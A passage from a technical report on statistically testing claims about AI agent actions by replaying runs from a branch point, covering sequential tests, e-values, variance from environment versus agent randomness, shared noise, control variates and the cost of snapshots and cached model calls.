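Unlike Wald's test, e-values don't require two success probabilities chosen in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose the bettor starts with £1 and doubts that the rollback's success probability is 0.5. Each success multiplies the money by 1.6 and each failure by 0.4. If the probability really is 0.5, the average multiplier is 1, so the bettor neither gains nor loses on average. The chance that the money ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a bettor who stopped at £20 would come out ahead on average. The overseer can therefore check the money after every replay, stop for any reason or add more replays later, and confirm the claim if the money reaches £20, with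 at most a 5% chance of a false confirmation.

The bettor's money equals the likelihood ratio in Wald's test, but the bound is 20 instead of 16, so confirmation takes seven straight successes instead of six. The guarantee holds even if the critic's 0.8 is wrong, but a bad bet can make it hard to win. If the true success probability is 0.6, a bettor who bets on 0.8 will usually lose money, even though 0.5 is also wrong.

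One solution is to spread the initial £1 evenly over bets on every possible success probability. After s successes and f failures in n replays, the winnings against a value q are

E(q) = s! f! / [(n + 1)! q^s (1 − q)^f].

The values of q for which E(q) is still below 20 form a 95% confidence sequence, which *Universal Inference* (2019) defines as a series of intervals that are all valid simultaneously. The true success probability has a 95% chance of lying inside every interval, so the overseer can stop whenever the current one answers the question. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee at only one sample size.

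| Result | Exact interval, fixed number of replays | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 successes in 5 | 28% to 99% | 21% to 99.8% |
| 13 in 16 | 54% to 96% | 45% to 98% |
| 80 in 100 | 71% to 87% | 65% to 91% |

After 100 replays, the confidence sequence is about one and a half times as wide as the exact interval. Making it equally narrow would take more than twice as many replays. It takes eight straight successes for the confidence sequence to exclude 0.5, compared with six for Wald's test to confirm the claim.

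An overseer can also stop early using Bayesian methods. The software in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops when the range of plausible values is narrow enough. The justification is that the posterior depends only on the prior and the results, not on why the overseer stopped. But this property doesn't limit false confirmations to 5% at every possible true value. With a uniform prior, four straight successes give a 97% probability that the rollback succeeds more than half the time. An overseer who stops at 95% would therefore wrongly confirm at least 1 in 16 claims when the true probability is exactly 0.5, and repeated checks would produce more false confirmations. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that early stopping leaves Bayes factors, the Bayesian form of the likelihood ratio, unaffected only under certain conditions on the prior and hypotheses.

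### Comparing the rollback with the restart

For a contrast claim, the overseer can replay the two actions in pairs and ignore every pair in which both succeed or both fail. If the actions are equally good, the rollback succeeds in half of the remaining pairs. If the rollback succeeds 80% of the time and the restart 50%, the rollback alone succeeds in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of all pairs and the restart alone in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, so the rollback succeeds in 80% of the remaining pairs.

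This is again a test of 0.5 against 0.8, so the same scoring rule works. Only half the pairs count, so getting the 11.4 results needed on average takes about 23 pairs, or 46 replays. If both actions succeed half the time, the average is 31 replays. The fixed comparison needed 58 replays.

Pairing discards some information. STEP, a method from Snyder and colleagues, uses the full success counts of both policies. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials, and STEP divides the 5% allowance for false positives equally among them. For each number of trials, a computer finds the largest set of results at which the test can stop without exceeding the allowance for the trials so far. It checks this at many closely spaced success rates, with both policies sharing the same rate, because equally good policies are the hardest case.

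The researchers tested STEP on recorded trials of real and simulated robots, alongside a method based on e-values.

| Task | Observed success rates | Trials per policy, STEP | Trials per policy, e-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 | 7 |
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 | 20 |
| Putting an aubergine in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 131 | 192 |
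| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 225 | 329 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 | Undecided after 100 |

The ranges for STEP come from varying the maximum number of trials from 50 to 500. The simulated tasks allowed only 1% false positives. The e-value method was as quick as STEP for large differences but slower for small ones, because it allows the evaluator to continue indefinitely.

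If the evaluators had known the towel-folding success rates in advance, the earlier formula for a one-sided fixed test with 80% power would have given about 16 trials per policy. STEP did not use fewer trials than that, but it didn't require anyone to guess the difference in success rates before starting. Early stopping also could not resolve the carrot comparison, which needs nearly 400 trials per policy by the same formula.

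### Success rates after early stopping

Even when a sequential test's verdict is reliable, the success rate observed when it stops can be misleading. Wald's test tends to confirm a claim just after a lucky run, so the observed rate is usually too high then. If the rollback's true success probability is 0.8, the observed rate among confirmed claims averages 88%. It also averages 88% when the true probability is 0.5 and the test confirms the claim by mistake. The observed rate is therefore almost no help in telling these two cases apart.

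Alongside the verdict, the overseer should report a confidence sequence rather than the raw rate. After six straight successes, the sequence above runs from 44% to 100%. It still includes 50%, even though Wald's test has confirmed the claim, because the sequence protects against errors at every possible value and stopping point. If the overseer also needs an accurate success rate, it can run a preset number of new replays and estimate the rate from those alone.

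### Parallel replays that finish at different times

Running replays in parallel creates another bias if successes and failures take different amounts of time. A successful agent often finishes early, while a failing one may continue until it runs out of steps. Suppose the overseer starts 20 replays of the rollback at once and enters each result into Wald's test as it arrives. If every success finishes before every failure, the test confirms the claim whenever at least six of the 20 succeed, which happens 98% of the time when the true success probability is 0.5.

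*Renewal Bias in Parallel Simulations of Absorbing Processes* (Reia and Fontanari, 2026) calculates a similar bias for computers that start a new simulation as soon as the last one ends. In its example, one outcome has a true probability of 25% but takes a fifth as long as the other on average, so it makes up 62.5% of the first simulations to finish. After an average of k completed simulations per computer, the remaining bias is about 3/(16k) when k is large, or about 2 percentage points for k = 10. Adding computers reduces random error but not this bias.

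Keeping only the first simulation from each computer makes the bias shrink much faster as the time limit increases, but the bias doesn't disappear while some simulations remain unfinished. *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* (2015) recommends using results in a predetermined order. For the rollback, the overseer numbers the replays before starting them and enters the results in that order, so a quick success in replay 7 isn't counted until replays 1 to 6 have finished. The step limit usually ensures that they do. If a replay hangs, the overseer should follow a rule written in advance, such as counting it as a failure after two hours, because dropping it would bring the bias back.

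## Separating the environment's randomness from the agent's

Fixed and sequential tests both assume that replays are independent and all have the same chance of success. Whether this holds depends on where the randomness after the branch point comes from and how the overseer samples it. For example, twenty replays of the rollback on one slow machine give a better estimate of its success rate on that machine than of its success rate in general.

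### Sources of randomness after the branch point

The most obvious source of randomness on the agent's side is sampling. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

The other source is the rounding that makes hosted models vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, investigated this variation in September 2025 and identified changing server load as the main cause, because load determines how many requests the server processes together (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company wrote replacement code that makes the output independent of that number, and with this code the model Qwen3-8B ran deterministically. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's page, reports 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical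 runs and an overhead of about 34% for full determinism.

Server load is hard to classify as the environment's randomness or the agent's, because other customers' traffic causes it but it affects the run by changing what the agent writes. A snapshot can't preserve it, so the overseer can count it as part of the agent's randomness.

The environment's randomness can come from flaky tests (which can pass and fail on the same code), network responses, and timing, such as whether the server finishes loading before the agent's next request. Machine resources can also affect whether the agent succeeds. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended memory and processor limits to no limits at all. Removing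 the limits reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5% and raised the success rate by 6 percentage points.

Increasing resources up to three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but didn't clearly raise the success rate, because most of the crashing runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4, because the agent could use methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software libraries. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points.

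Some conditions change too slowly to show up as differences between replays. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day but didn't measure the effect. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and warns that environments drift as outside software changes. Replays run in one afternoon may share such conditions, so their results can agree closely and still fail to predict the following week's results.

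| Source | Side | To hold it fixed | To redraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Agent | Reuse the seed, on a model the overseer runs | Use a new seed |
| Server load | Agent | Use code that ignores batch size, or send one request at a time | Call the hosted model again at another time |
| Flaky tests | Environment | Fix the seed, test order and clock | Change them for each replay |
| Timing | Environment | Use a simulator; rarely possible on live systems | Start a new branch |
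| Network responses | Environment | Return recorded responses | Contact the live service |
| Memory and processor | Environment | Reserve one machine with set limits | Assign a new machine |

### Why nine benchmark runs are not nine replays

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of this randomness so far, using 60,000 task attempts. They ran all 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten supposedly identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

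Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. With DeepSWE-preview in one harness, two runs still diverged, typically at the 56th token instead of the 5th, and the success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2's success rate hardly changed. An overseer who lowers the temperature to get steadier replays may therefore be testing a much weaker continuation policy.

The earliest differences must come from the model, because they appear before any tool has returned output. But every run used new randomness for both the model and the environment, so the experiment can't show how much the environment contributed to later differences.

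Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, with 5% significance and 80% power. Each run attempts all 500 tasks, so nine runs are 4,500 attempts. The nine-run figure doesn't apply to replays of a single action, because it assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which describes a 500-task average. A single replay scores either 0 or 1, so its standard deviation can be as high as 50 points. By the same formula, detecting a 2-point difference between two actions that succeed about half the time takes about 9,800 replays of each.

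If every task had DeepSWE-preview's average success probability of 34.4%, the standard deviation of a run's score would be √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation was lower, at 1.5 points, because the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, and those tasks add little variation between runs.

Multiplying the square of 0.015 by 500 gives 0.11, the average variance of an attempt at a given task. That is about half of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23, the variance of an attempt at a randomly chosen task. The other half comes from differences between tasks. (This is a rough split, because ten runs give only a rough standard deviation and the calculation assumes that tasks within a run are independent.)

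### Splitting the variance of one action

An overseer can divide the variance of a single action's outcome in the same way, with environment draws in place of tasks. Let W be the environment draw, meaning everything outside the agent that the overseer could hold fixed after the branch point. Let q(W) be the rollback's success probability under that draw, and p its average over all draws. The law of total variance then gives

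p(1 − p) = E[q(W)(1 − q(W))] + Var(q(W)).

The first term is the average variance that remains when the environment is fixed, and the second is the variance between environments. The formula holds because the first term equals p − E[q²] and the second equals E[q²] − p², which add up to p − p².

Suppose the cluster is equally likely to put the server on a fast or a slow machine, and that the rollback succeeds 80% of the time on a fast one and 40% on a slow one. The rollback's overall success probability is 0.6, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance is 0.16 on a fast machine and 0.24 on a slow one, for an average of 0.20. The remaining 0.04 comes from the difference in success rates between fast and slow machines.

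Differences between environment draws account for 0.04/0.24, or 1/6, of the variance. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation. It is also the correlation between the outcomes of two replays that share an environment draw.

Besides the agent's own randomness, the other 0.20 includes environmental randomness that the overseer can't hold fixed and interactions between the agent's randomness and the environment's. Suppose there are two equally common types of machine, each fixed by a different repair, and the agent picks between the two repairs at random. The success rate is 50% on both types, so none of the variance is between machines, even though the machine type affects the outcome of every run.

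### What sixteen replays are worth

If the overseer makes k environment draws and runs m continuations on each, the estimated success probability has variance

Var(q)/k + E[q(1 − q)]/(km).

In the example, four draws with four continuations each give a variance of 0.04/4 + 0.20/16 = 0.0225. The variance for n independent replays is 0.24/n, so the sixteen replays give the same precision as 0.24/0.0225, or about 10.7, independent ones. That number is the effective sample size. The earlier correction for correlated replays gives the same answer, 16/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 16/1.5, where ρ is the intraclass correlation.

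| Draws | Continuations per draw | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 12 points | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 13 points | 13.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 points | 10.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 points | 7.4 |
| 1 | 16 | 23 points | 4.6 |

With a single draw of the machine, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ = 6, however many continuations the overseer runs. Extra continuations give a more precise estimate of the rollback's success rate on that machine, but no information about its success rate on the other kind of machine.

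Ignoring this can greatly increase a test's rate of false confirmations. The 18-replay test confirms the critic's claim if at least 13 replays succeed, so it wrongly confirms the claim 4.8% of the time when the rollback's success probability is 0.5. Suppose that 0.5 is an average of 0.7 on fast machines and 0.3 on slow ones, and all 18 replays run on the same randomly chosen machine. The test then confirms the claim 53% of the time on a fast machine and almost never on a slow one, which makes the overall rate of false confirmations about 27%.

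The simplest remedy is to redraw the environment's randomness for every replay. The replays are then independent, so the ordinary tests are valid and the overseer doesn't need to know the intraclass correlation. Running several continuations per draw makes sense only when a new draw takes much more time or compute than a continuation.

### Estimating the two parts

To measure the environment's share, the overseer needs at least two continuations per draw. Suppose four draws with four continuations each give 4, 3, 2 and 1 successes, so the success rates q̂ are 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%. The variance within draws is the average of

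m q̂(1 − q̂)/(m − 1),

where m is 4. The division by m − 1 corrects for the tendency of small samples to understate variance. The result is 0.208.

The sample variance of the four success rates is 0.104. Part of this is chance, because four continuations give only a rough estimate of each draw's success rate. The variance within draws is 0.208, so chance accounts for about 0.208/4 = 0.052, leaving 0.052 as the variance between draws. The estimated intraclass correlation is 0.052/(0.052 + 0.208), or 0.2.

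This estimate is very unreliable. Even if the environment made no difference and the ten successes fell at random among the sixteen replays, they would be spread at least this unevenly across the draws a third of the time. If the draws had given 3, 3, 2 and 2 successes, the estimated variance between draws would have been −0.052. The overseer would report zero because a variance can't be negative, but that wouldn't show that the environment has no effect.

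Comparing pairs of replays that share a draw shows how much data a good estimate needs. In the example with fast and slow machines, the two outcomes in a pair match 60% of the time, compared with 52% for independent replays. Reliably detecting this difference would take about 240 pairs, which is far more data than testing the critic's claim would take. An overseer who handles many claims in the same environment can combine the data from those claims. For a single claim, it is better to use a new draw for each replay.

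### Fixing the environment changes the claim

The rollback succeeds 80% of the time on the fast machine, so the threshold claim with θ = 0.8 is true there, but it is false when the success rate is averaged over both machines. An overseer who holds the environment fixed tests the claim only for that environment.

Replaying on only one machine can even reverse a contrast claim. Suppose the restart succeeds half the time on either machine, and choosing the rollback instead raises the success rate by 30 percentage points on a fast machine but lowers it by 10 on a slow one, for an average gain of 10. Replays on only the slow machine would tend to favour the restart, even though the rollback is better on average.

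If the company wants to write the rollback into the agent's standing instructions, the overseer should resample the environment from the conditions the agent will face. The replays should use the same mix of machines and memory limits as production and, as Anthropic recommends for public benchmarks, run at different times and on different days. Replays in a sandbox with half the production server's memory would not test whether the rollback works in production.

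Holding the environment fixed makes sense if the claim is about the conditions during this outage. If the log shows that the server was on a slow machine, the relevant success probability is 40%, not 60%. This comes closer to answering the customer's question about the recorded run, although the agent's randomness and any unrecorded events still vary. It also makes sense to control a disturbance that exists only in the test set-up. Terminal-Bench did so in version 4.0 by running tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. Version 4.0 had fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

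The overseer also has to decide in advance how to count crashes. Suppose 50% of replays succeed and 5.8% crash, and all the crashed replays would have failed anyway, as most did in Anthropic's experiment. Dropping the crashed replays would raise the success rate from 50% to 53%. The error would be larger if one action needed more memory than the other and so crashed more often.

The overseer should therefore add a line describing the environment to the claim template, such as "a new production machine for each replay, live network, crashes count as failures".

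### Giving both actions the same luck

For a contrast claim, the overseer can deliberately give the two actions the same luck. A replay of the restart and a replay of the rollback form a pair with the same environment draw, and the next pair gets a new one. The difference between the two outcomes has variance

Var(Y_B − Y_A) = Var(Y_B) + Var(Y_A) − 2 Cov(Y_A, Y_B).

Suppose the restart succeeds 40% of the time and the rollback 60%, so each outcome has a variance of 0.24. If the replays are independent, their covariance is zero and the difference between outcomes has a variance of 0.48. If sharing the environment's randomness within each pair of replays raised the covariance to 0.12, the variance of the difference would fall to 0.24, and half as many pairs would be needed. The average difference would still be 20 percentage points, because sharing doesn't change how often each action succeeds.

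Testing both actions under the same random conditions can also make the comparison worse. In the earlier example of two clusters, the restart worked on machines 1–4 in both clusters, while the rollback worked on machines 1–6 in the first and 5–10 in the second. The table gives the number of pairs needed for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, using the normal approximation.

| Luck shared within a pair | Covariance | Variance of the difference | Pairs needed |
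|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.48 | 95 |
| Enough for a correlation of 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 48 |
| Machine, first cluster | 0.16 | 0.16 | 32 |
| Machine, second cluster | −0.24 | 0.96 | 189 |

In the second cluster, every machine that suits one action is bad for the other, so sharing the machine doubles the number of pairs needed. The estimated difference is still unbiased, but an overseer who used the formula for independent replays would overestimate its precision.

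An overseer who shares only the environment can't save more than the environment's part of the variance. If the agent's randomness is independent in the two replays, then

Cov(Y_A, Y_B) = Cov(q_A(W), q_B(W)),

which is at most 0.04 if each action has a variance of 0.04 between environments. The variance of the difference falls from 0.48 to 0.40 at best, a saving of one replay in six. A covariance of 0.12 would be possible only if the agent's luck were shared too, or if the environment played a much larger part.

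Starting both actions from the same snapshot does not by itself make their outcomes correlated. Li and colleagues prove that comparing a run with a branch reduces training noise only if the two outcomes are correlated strongly enough, and they present this as a condition to check. They sample the continuations independently, so the covariance between outcomes from a single restored state is zero.

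Reusing a seed may not give two replays the same randomness. If the rollback triggers one extra random draw, every later draw in that replay shifts by one place, so the same event can get different random numbers in the two replays. The overseer can avoid this by calculating each random number from the seed and the name of the event, such as "third request to the package server". This works in a simulator or with recorded services, but not on a live network, where the overseer can't set a seed.

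### Sharing the agent's luck token by token

The agent's luck lies mostly in its choice of tokens, and an overseer who controls the model's sampler can share that as well. In the Gumbel-max method, the sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for every possible token and converts it to noise g = −log(−log u). It then picks the token with the highest value of

log(probability of the token) + g.

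Each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. Two replays share luck if they use the same noise.

Suppose the agent's next word is either "check" or "wait". The model gives "check" a probability of 0.6 after the restart and 0.7 after the rollback. If the two replays are sampled independently, they produce different words 46% of the time. Using the same Gumbel noise for both reduces this to 10%, the lowest rate possible for these probabilities.

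Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used this method to compare language models. They gave two Llama models, with about 1 and 3 billion parameters, the same multiple-choice computer science questions and the same noise. With shared noise, they needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference between the models' scores equally accurately. For very similar models, such as compressed versions of the same one, the reduction reached 75%. For very different models, the correlation between scores was close to zero and sharing noise did not reduce the number of samples needed.

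These savings probably won't carry over to agent replays. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared different models on the same prompt, while an overseer compares the same model after two different actions. Their main experiment also used single-letter answers, so shared noise had to align only one choice. They report similar results for longer answers to mathematics and programming problems, but an agent's continuation is far longer and depends on what its tools return.

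After the rollback and the restart, the message histories differ from the first token. The noise for token 50 might produce a file name in one replay and a verb in the other, so sharing the noise no longer makes the replays behave alike. Even if the histories started out almost the same and shared noise gave the same token 99% of the time, the two texts would still be identical after 100 tokens in only 37% of pairs, and after 500 tokens in fewer than 1%. Shah considers sharing random numbers across diverging histories difficult and leaves it for future work.

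Sharing noise also changes any measure that counts wins. Suppose the rollback succeeds 60% of the time and the restart 40%. With independent replays, the rollback alone succeeds in 36% of pairs and the restart alone in 16%. If shared noise aligns the outcomes as closely as possible, the rollback alone succeeds in 20% of pairs and the restart alone in none. The difference is 20 points in both cases, but only with shared noise does the rollback never do worse than the restart. In one of Corvelo Benz and colleagues' comparisons, two versions of the same Llama model tied for first place with independent samples, but only one ranked first when they shared noise. The overseer should therefore report the difference between the success rates rather than the share of pairs that the rollback won.

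Shared token noise cannot determine what would have happened in the recorded run. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible results. Their probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% under one action, and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% under another. A common way to sample is to lay the results end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point. Suppose the first action led to result 2. If the results are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same point gives result 3 under the second action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives result 4. Both orders give every result the correct probability under each action.

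Result 3 is an odd answer, because the second action makes it less likely and leaves the chance of result 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose a rule called counterfactual stability to exclude such answers. The result may change from i to j only if the new action multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. They prove that the Gumbel-max method follows this rule, but the rule is an assumption that can't be tested with data.

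### Subtracting luck that can be measured

A control variate is a quantity that the overseer measures in each replay and whose average is known in advance. Suppose the cluster chooses between fast and slow machines with equal probability, and the rollback succeeds 80% of the time on fast machines and 40% on slow ones. Its expected success rate is then 60%. If 11 of 16 replays run on fast machines, the expected rate for that mix is (11 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.4)/16, or 67.5%. Fast machines add 40 points to the success rate, so the overseer subtracts 40 × (11/16 − 1/2) = 7.5 points from the observed rate to correct for the extra fast machines.

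In general, let C be the measured quantity and μ its known average. The overseer replaces each outcome Y with

Y − β(C − μ).

The best β is Cov(Y, C)/Var(C), which reduces the variance by a share equal to the squared correlation between Y and C. In the machine example this share is again 1/6, so 16 corrected replays give about the same precision as 19 uncorrected ones. The overseer could also remove this kind of luck by assigning eight replays to each type of machine from the start.

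Backgammon programs have long used a similar correction. To judge a position, a program runs a rollout, playing the position out many times with random dice. After each roll, it compares its evaluation of the resulting position with the average evaluation over all possible rolls. The difference measures how lucky the roll was, and the program subtracts it from the final score. These differences average zero even if the evaluations are poor, so poor evaluations remove less noise but don't bias the result. AIVAT, a method for evaluating poker players, extends the correction to the random choices of players whose strategies are known.

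An overseer could do something similar with a model that predicts the chance of success after each proposed action. At a given step, the agent proposes several extra actions that it doesn't execute. The luck of the step is the predicted chance of success for the action taken minus the average prediction for the extra ones. All the actions come from the same policy, so this luck averages to zero. The method requires extra model calls but no extra continuations, and it doesn't help if the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes.

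A control variate biases the result if its assumed average is wrong. If the cluster chooses fast machines 60% of the time, a correction that assumes 50% makes the rollback look 4 points worse than it is. The result is also biased if the action affects the quantity used for the correction. For example, the rollback may succeed because it lets the agent finish in fewer steps. Correcting both actions to the same average number of steps would then remove part of the benefit the overseer wants to measure. Choosing β from the same few replays can also add a small bias, so fixing β beforehand is safer.

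### Predicting shared luck with a learned model

When runs can't share a random seed for the environment, a model can be trained to infer the environment's luck in a recorded run, as in Kim and colleagues' *Look Back*. During training, their method generates several alternative runs with that same luck but new randomness for the agent. It then compares each run's score with the average score of the others, so that luck common to all of them cancels out.

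Kim and colleagues distinguish common luck, which affects all actions equally, from interaction, the part of an action's effect that changes with luck. In the first cluster, the standard deviation of the common luck is 0.45 and that of the interaction is 0.20. In the second, they are 0 and 0.49, which is why sharing the machine backfires there. The researchers prove that their method is less noisy than independent branches if the common luck is at least 1 + √(m + 4) times the interaction, where m is the number of runs compared. For four runs this is about 3.8. The condition isn't necessary, since the first cluster benefits from sharing without meeting it.

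They tested the method on a browser game in which a dinosaur must avoid obstacles. With a learned model, agents trained using the method hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with a model that generated independent branches. But the 7.9% figure had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across 15 training runs, so a few failed runs may explain much of the difference. They did not test language-model agents.

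The method is unbiased when the model's predictions are exact, but an imperfect model can introduce a bias that grows with its errors. Oberst and Sontag showed how serious this bias can be in a simulation of intensive care. They learned a model from 1,000 simulated patient histories with the glucose and diabetes data removed. The model predicted that a new treatment policy would do better than the one the patients had received, although the new policy was actually worse. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have survived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Reusing the randomness from the recorded histories made this mistake easier to find but didn't correct it.

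An overseer who can run real replays can use such a model's predictions as a control variate instead of relying on them alone. The overseer averages the difference between actual and predicted outcomes over a few real replays, then adds the average prediction over many simulated environment draws. If real and simulated draws come from the same distribution, the model's errors cancel out on average. If predictions and outcomes have a correlation of 0.7, scaling the predictions by the best coefficient β would roughly halve the number of real replays needed.

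## What each branch costs and how to spread replays

Even with a good predictive model, the overseer needs some real replays. The resources each replay takes depend on how the overseer restores the state, how far into the run the branch point is, and how long the agent continues from there.

### A formula for one replay

The overseer pays to restore the state, run the agent and check the result. Most of the money usually goes on model calls. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the software sends it the whole message history before every action. Providers reduce this cost through prompt caching. They store the processed history and charge much less when a later call begins with the same text.

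Suppose the history contains H tokens at the branch point. Each later step adds g tokens, of which the agent writes y, and the continuation takes J model calls. A replay then costs

C = R + c_read[JH + gJ(J − 1)/2] + c_store Jg + c_write Jy + M + K.

R is the cost of restoring the state, M the cost of machine time during the continuation, and K the cost of the final check. The other three terms are prices per token for reading from the cache, storing new text there, and generating text. The expression in square brackets is the number of tokens the model rereads. On every call, it rereads the original H tokens plus whatever the continuation has added so far.

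### A 60-step run branched at step 43

Suppose an agent fails after 60 steps and a critic objects to its action at step 43. The instructions take up 5,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,000, of which the agent writes 300. The history before step 43 is therefore 47,000 tokens long. After the overseer forces action B, the agent has 17 steps left.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing a million tokens in the cache for five minutes cost $5, and rereading them cost $0.20. The table compares a branch at step 43 with one at step 5, assuming that the agent uses all its remaining steps and that an earlier replay has cached the shared history.

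| | Branch at step 5 | Branch at step 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 55 | 17 |
| Tokens reread | 1,980,000 | 935,000 |
| Cost of rereading | $0.396 | $0.187 |
| Cost of storing new text | $0.275 | $0.085 |
| Cost of generating text | $0.330 | $0.102 |
| Total for the model | $1.00 | $0.37 |
| Total without caching | $8.47 | $3.91 |

The early branch costs 2.7 times as much as the late one. At these prices, the 18-replay threshold test would cost about $7 at step 43 and $18 at step 5, and the 58-replay comparison of two actions would cost about $22 and $58. The number of replays alone doesn't show this difference. For example, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) reduced the average number of replays per simulated failure from 56.3 to 25.3 in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, but how much money such a reduction saves depends on which replays it removes.

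The example assumes an agent that writes little. If it wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning at each step, generating them would cost $0.68 at step 43, more than everything else combined. Very long histories can also raise the price per token. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, even if most of the prompt is cached. OpenAI doubled the input price of GPT-6 Astra for long contexts.

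Caching works only if the overseer schedules the replays around it. The first replay has to store the 47,000 shared tokens, which adds $0.23. If 20 replays start at the same moment, the history isn't in the cache yet, and each replay may incur this charge, which would add about $4.30 to a bill of $7.70. The overseer can avoid this by waiting for the first model call to finish before starting the other 19 replays. The cache can also expire during a command that runs for longer than five minutes, in which case the next call has to store the whole history again.

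Discounts for slow processing are of limited use because an agent needs the result of each action before it can choose the next one. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a 30% discount for background requests with a two-hour completion window and a 40% discount with an eight-hour window. At those speeds, 17 calls could take up to 34 hours with the shorter window and 136 with the longer one. The overseer can run many replays in parallel during that time, but slow changes in the environment then become a bigger concern.

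### Snapshots and re-execution

The overseer can restore the state before step 43 by loading a snapshot or re-executing the first 42 actions. Re-execution needs no model calls because the actions are already in the log. If each command takes five seconds, re-execution takes 210 seconds. A continuation of 17 steps also needs a model call at each step, so it takes about 255 seconds if each call takes ten seconds.

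At Anthropic's rate of $0.08 per hour for a running agent session, 210 seconds of re-execution costs half a cent. But re-executing the actions for each of 18 replays, run one after another, would add about an hour. An overseer without a snapshot should instead re-execute the actions once, take a snapshot at step 43 and start every replay from it, which cuts the added time to about three and a half minutes.

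*DeltaBox* compares several ways of restoring an agent's sandbox during searches up to 15 steps deep. Copying the files back and rerunning the commands took 14.2 seconds on average, with 51% of that time spent on the commands and 45% on restarting the agent and reloading its indexes. Two other snapshot systems, E2B and CubeSandbox, took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds. Its own system took under 2 milliseconds because it restores only what has changed. Saving about half a second per restore matters in searches that restore a state after nearly every step, but hardly matters for a single claim when the continuation takes four minutes.

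Re-execution may also fail to reach the right state. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, re-execution reproduced the recorded error in 65 of 80 cases. Leftovers from earlier tasks were a main cause of the other 15 failures, and the researchers had to rebuild those states by hand and save snapshots. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes retrying a re-execution up to three times when differences in screen timing made it diverge. If each of 42 steps reproduces correctly 99% of the time, all 42 do so 66% of the time, so the overseer needs about 1.5 attempts on average per restored state.

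The overseer has to save snapshots before anyone knows which step a critic will challenge. With E2B, saving one takes about 1.07 seconds, so saving after every step would add roughly a minute to a 60-step run. Storage can be a bigger problem. For a sandbox with 1 GB of process memory and 10 GB of files, 60 full copies need 660 GB. In the *DeltaBox* measurements, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files, so storing one full copy and then only the changes would take about 18 GB. The overseer could instead save a full snapshot every ten steps. To reach step 43, it would then load the snapshot from after step 40 and re-execute the actions from steps 41 and 42.

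Checking that a snapshot restores faithfully adds a small fixed overhead per branch point. For example, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) checked this by restoring five clones and comparing their fingerprints.

Restoring only part of an earlier state saves work up front but can use more tokens overall. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) restored full sandboxes but gave each one to a new agent without the earlier message history. In one case, the new agent used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful attempt from the beginning used about 90,000 over 11, partly because the new agent had to rediscover what the previous one already knew. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes snapshots that include the dialogue as well as the tools, which avoids this repeated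 work. Restoring only part of the machine can also make attempts fail. On a task whose progress was stored in a database, Graviet and Shah's agents succeeded in four of five attempts from a full snapshot and in none of five when only the code changes were restored.

### The bill for Counterfactual Rollout Replay

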